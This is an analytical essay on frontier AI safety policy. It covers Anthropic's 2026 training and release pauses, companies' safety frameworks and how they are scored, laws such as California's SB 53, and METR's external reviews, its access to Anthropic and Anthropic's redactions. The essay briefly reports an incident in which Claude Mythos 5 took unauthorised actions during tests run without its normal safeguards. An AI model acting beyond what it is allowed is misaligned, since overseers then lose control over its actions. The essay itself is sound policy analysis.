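Another commenter compared the promise to nuclear deterrence. A threat to retaliate is supposed to prevent the first strike, although carrying it out afterwards helps nobody. Similarly, a believable promise to pause might have discouraged a race, but only if everyone expected Anthropic to keep it even when pausing looked like a mistake. But unlike retaliation, a pause does not punish the rival, and Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind Anthropic would welcome one.

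Habryka argues more broadly that "if-then commitments are dead" and that safety researchers wasted a great deal of effort on them. Karnofsky disagrees, saying that testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards has changed how companies behave. He also sees even less political support for slowing AI directly. Habryka's claim is too sweeping, since a commitment of this kind did lead Anthropic to activate its ASL-3 safeguards. But the company abandoned the approach for levels where it would likely have led to a long halt.

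METR's position has changed less visibly. Beth Barnes, its head, replied to Habryka that METR's main purpose is to keep an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise, and that this has been fairly constant. She acknowledged that she might have emphasized conditional commitments more in the past.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic paused some work after it gave up the commitment. In late July it reported two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Both happened during tests deliberately run without the models' normal cyber safeguards. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude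 took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

Anthropic's public position was also changing. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the company's view that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. By September, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

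On 30 November, Amodei announced several further measures. Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep pace. Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) adds that the pause will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harm. The pause does not by itself stop Anthropic from using new models internally.

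Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Pretraining will begin in January instead of November, "at least six weeks" late, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei says the company wanted better security for the weights and better alignment first, and that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Dozens of technical staff have already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following.

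In a separate experiment on internal use, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei wants legislation to set a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic's measures fall short of a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He describes the company's measures as voluntary and unilateral, and the RSP apparently did not require them, since version 3.4 contains no automatic pause. Anthropic held back training because it decided that its safeguards were not good enough for the next model,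 which resembles what METR proposed in 2023. But the passage on the delay does not name a test that security or alignment must pass before training starts.

Karnofsky had warned that crossing the old policy's highest AI research threshold would require a unilateral pause or slowdown. The definitions have changed since then, so it is uncertain whether Anthropic's models would have crossed it, but a halt under the old policy could have lasted far longer than six weeks.

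Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime and Anthropic can use what it learns when training begins. This is probably a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, in Lifland's model this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

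The value of keeping the lead is also disputed. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards better practices, but concedes that a company that is behind can also do this to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this concession as a reason not to race for first place. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but this is weak evidence that longer pauses would be affordable, since investors may have judged this one to be small.

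Some readers doubted that it was a pause at all. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought a false public claim would be too risky because an employee would expose it. An extension in January would be more convincing than the original delay, since Anthropic would then be holding back a model because its safeguards had missed a target.

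## Accountability and adoption by companies and governments

A company that announces a pause usually knows far more about its models and safeguards than anyone outside it. The accountability component of the 2023 proposal deals with this gap, and METR makes four demands in it:

- Execution: the developer makes sure that its staff carry out the policy's commitments as intended.
- Verification: the people with most at stake can check that this is happening, or notice if it isn't.
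- Criticism: third parties have opportunities to critique.
- Orderly change: the developer does not revise the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

A company can largely manage execution itself, for instance by putting one executive in charge and auditing its own work. It can also take its time over revisions and explain them. But verification requires an outsider who can see what the company did. Criticism depends on both the company and outsiders. If the company publishes its policy, critics can argue that a limit is too high, but they still can't tell whether anyone ran the tests properly.

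### Adoption by other companies

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. ARC Evals had hoped that more than one developer would have a policy within a few months, and this part of its forecast came true.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks both work much like an RSP. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets them for misuse, AI research and misalignment.

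At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, according to the latest update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

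It is hard to say how much of this METR caused. Anthropic credited ARC Evals in writing, which is good evidence of influence on the first policy. METR says it introduced the concept, but this does not establish that OpenAI or Google DeepMind took their designs from METR. They could have followed Anthropic's example, or reached a similar design because they had similar worries.

All five of the 2023 components reappear in METR's surveys of company policies. The first survey, in August 2024, covered three policies, and the 2025 update counts nine elements across twelve. METR does not sort these elements under the 2023 headings, but they fit without much forcing:

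| 2023 component | Element in METR's 2025 survey | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Protections | Security for model weights | 11 |
| Protections | Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Evaluation | Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |
| Evaluation | Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Response | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
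| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Accountability | Updates to the policy | 12 |

Every company in METR's survey mentions oversight, but Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI give no conditions for halting development. By METR's count, Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, so their policies lack the trigger that the 2023 design depends on. The survey predates Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026.

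METR has since drafted two example frameworks, one of them for developers behind the frontier. The 2023 guide had also offered those developers a much simpler kind of RSP. In *Published company policies*, METR calls the drafts illustrative and says they are not recommendations.

### What the frameworks promise

METR's survey records whether a policy contains an element, so a company can get credit for a very weak sentence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examines how much the wording commits each company to do. The team works at SaferAI, a risk management organisation, and includes Siméon Campos, who criticised RSPs in 2023 for ignoring conventional risk management.

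They scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process, with equal weight for each of the four areas. A company gets 0% on a criterion its framework never mentions and 100% for an exemplary provision. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

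Anthropic scored highest with 34%, ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting provisions their competitors already have.

The gap is widest in governance, the area closest to METR's accountability component. The best available provisions would score 75% there, while the median company scored 20%. Only Anthropic gave any detail about a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies can make these arrangements without outside help or advances in the science of testing.

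Stelling and colleagues found that most companies describe pausing with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which leave them free not to pause. It is also unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. An outsider can't predict from such a policy whether the company will pause, or show afterwards that it broke a commitment. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards decline across the industry without any company falling behind the others.

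They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. For instance, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final version of the framework, from August, no longer contained specific thresholds. The timing does not prove why xAI removed them, but a change like this should come with an explanation. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card (a public document on a model's capabilities and test results), although it had committed to sharing such results.

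Anthropic has been more open about its revisions and publicly defended the largest of them at length. But METR lists four versions of Anthropic's RSP from September 2023 to May 2025 and five more since February 2026, so readers have to keep rereading it to know what the company currently promises.

The scores compare young policies with an aspirational standard, which Campos and others had set out in earlier work. They cover only what companies wrote down, so a company can score badly despite good private practices, or score well while ignoring its own policy. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The ranking depends heavily on the choice of criteria. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind here, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The findings about vague wording are more reliable, since anyone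 can check them against the published policies.

### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, which was previously voluntary. Among other things, the framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and it must cover models used only inside the company. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These requirements partly meet METR's demands for execution and orderly change.

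The law does not name a capability at which development must stop, but it requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. Continuing development might therefore break the law, but only if the developer had promised to pause. This gives companies a reason to promise less. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small next to the cost of training a leading model, and Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what would count as a violation. Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, so breaking a promise in its RSP may not break the law.

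New York's RAISE Act also makes large developers publish safety protocols and follow them. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law, which has no such ban.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a pause. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. This closely resembles the 2023 idea of a limit. Signatories may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks, which may mean withholding the model or withdrawing it from the market.

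Each signatory to the Code decides for itself what counts as acceptable. Signing is also voluntary, because a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Code's main advantage over a company policy is that signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can at least question them. METR gives that office technical help and may influence it that way, but this isn't evidence that METR shaped the Code.

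### Outside checks on Anthropic

Anthropic's main accountability tool is the Risk Report, a periodic public assessment of the risks from its models that its RSP has required since version 3.0. The policy requires external review of these reports only in certain circumstances. When Anthropic introduced this requirement, it said that its models did not yet call for such a review, so METR's review of the first report, published in May 2026, was voluntary.

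The terms of these reviews matter as much as their findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it entirely, which would have allowed the company to suppress an unwelcome review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording after feedback but none of their conclusions. Readers know this only because METR discloses it.

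Anthropic has since offered METR better terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it withholds some safety information from the public because attackers could use part of it and part is commercially sensitive. It would instead let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Under this arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work.

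METR's study of AI research at Anthropic began two months before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. This access let them learn far more than a reviewer can from a finished report, though Lorica notes that they still had only restricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

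### Redactions and independence

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It did so at the top of its report, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private.

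The right to disclose redactions stops a company from quietly removing inconvenient evidence and leaving readers with a misleading report. Readers know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters. But they can't repeat METR's analysis of the missing evidence or judge whether METR interpreted it well, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

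METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report says otherwise, none of the four companies withheld anything important to its conclusions, so heavy redaction is not inevitable. The November study, by contrast, was about how quickly Anthropic is improving its models, which competitors would very much like to know.

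Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could judge difficult questions for themselves and tell which evaluators were competent. Companies would also find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. The November report falls well short of this standard, mostly because of Anthropic's redactions.

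The writer SE Gyges argues that METR is not independent enough for its judgement to be worth relying on. METR does depend on AI companies for access to their models and free use of them, and Anthropic could presumably end its access. METR also helped invent the kind of policy it now helps check, and it advised Anthropic before the company published its own.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, according to Bot Mutiny. It also has other funding, and METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. Under Anthropic's own test, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets the financial conditions, but operational independence is harder to achieve because nobody can study a company's unreleased models without its cooperation.

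METR's published findings are better evidence of its independence than its funding is. In May METR judged Anthropic's argument about automated AI research inadequate, and in November it found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. An evaluator mainly concerned with keeping its access would have been tempted to soften both findings. But METR sees only what companies agree to show it, and it has tried to dispel the idea that it officially oversees the leading companies and that it would tell the public if anything alarming were happening.

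Liam Byrne, who chairs a British House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, writing that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepting that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a reason not to publish information doesn't justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee. Byrne has a good point, since Anthropic's stated worry is about competitors. A confidential copy could still leak, but the company already accepted a similar risk when it let METR's staff see the evidence.
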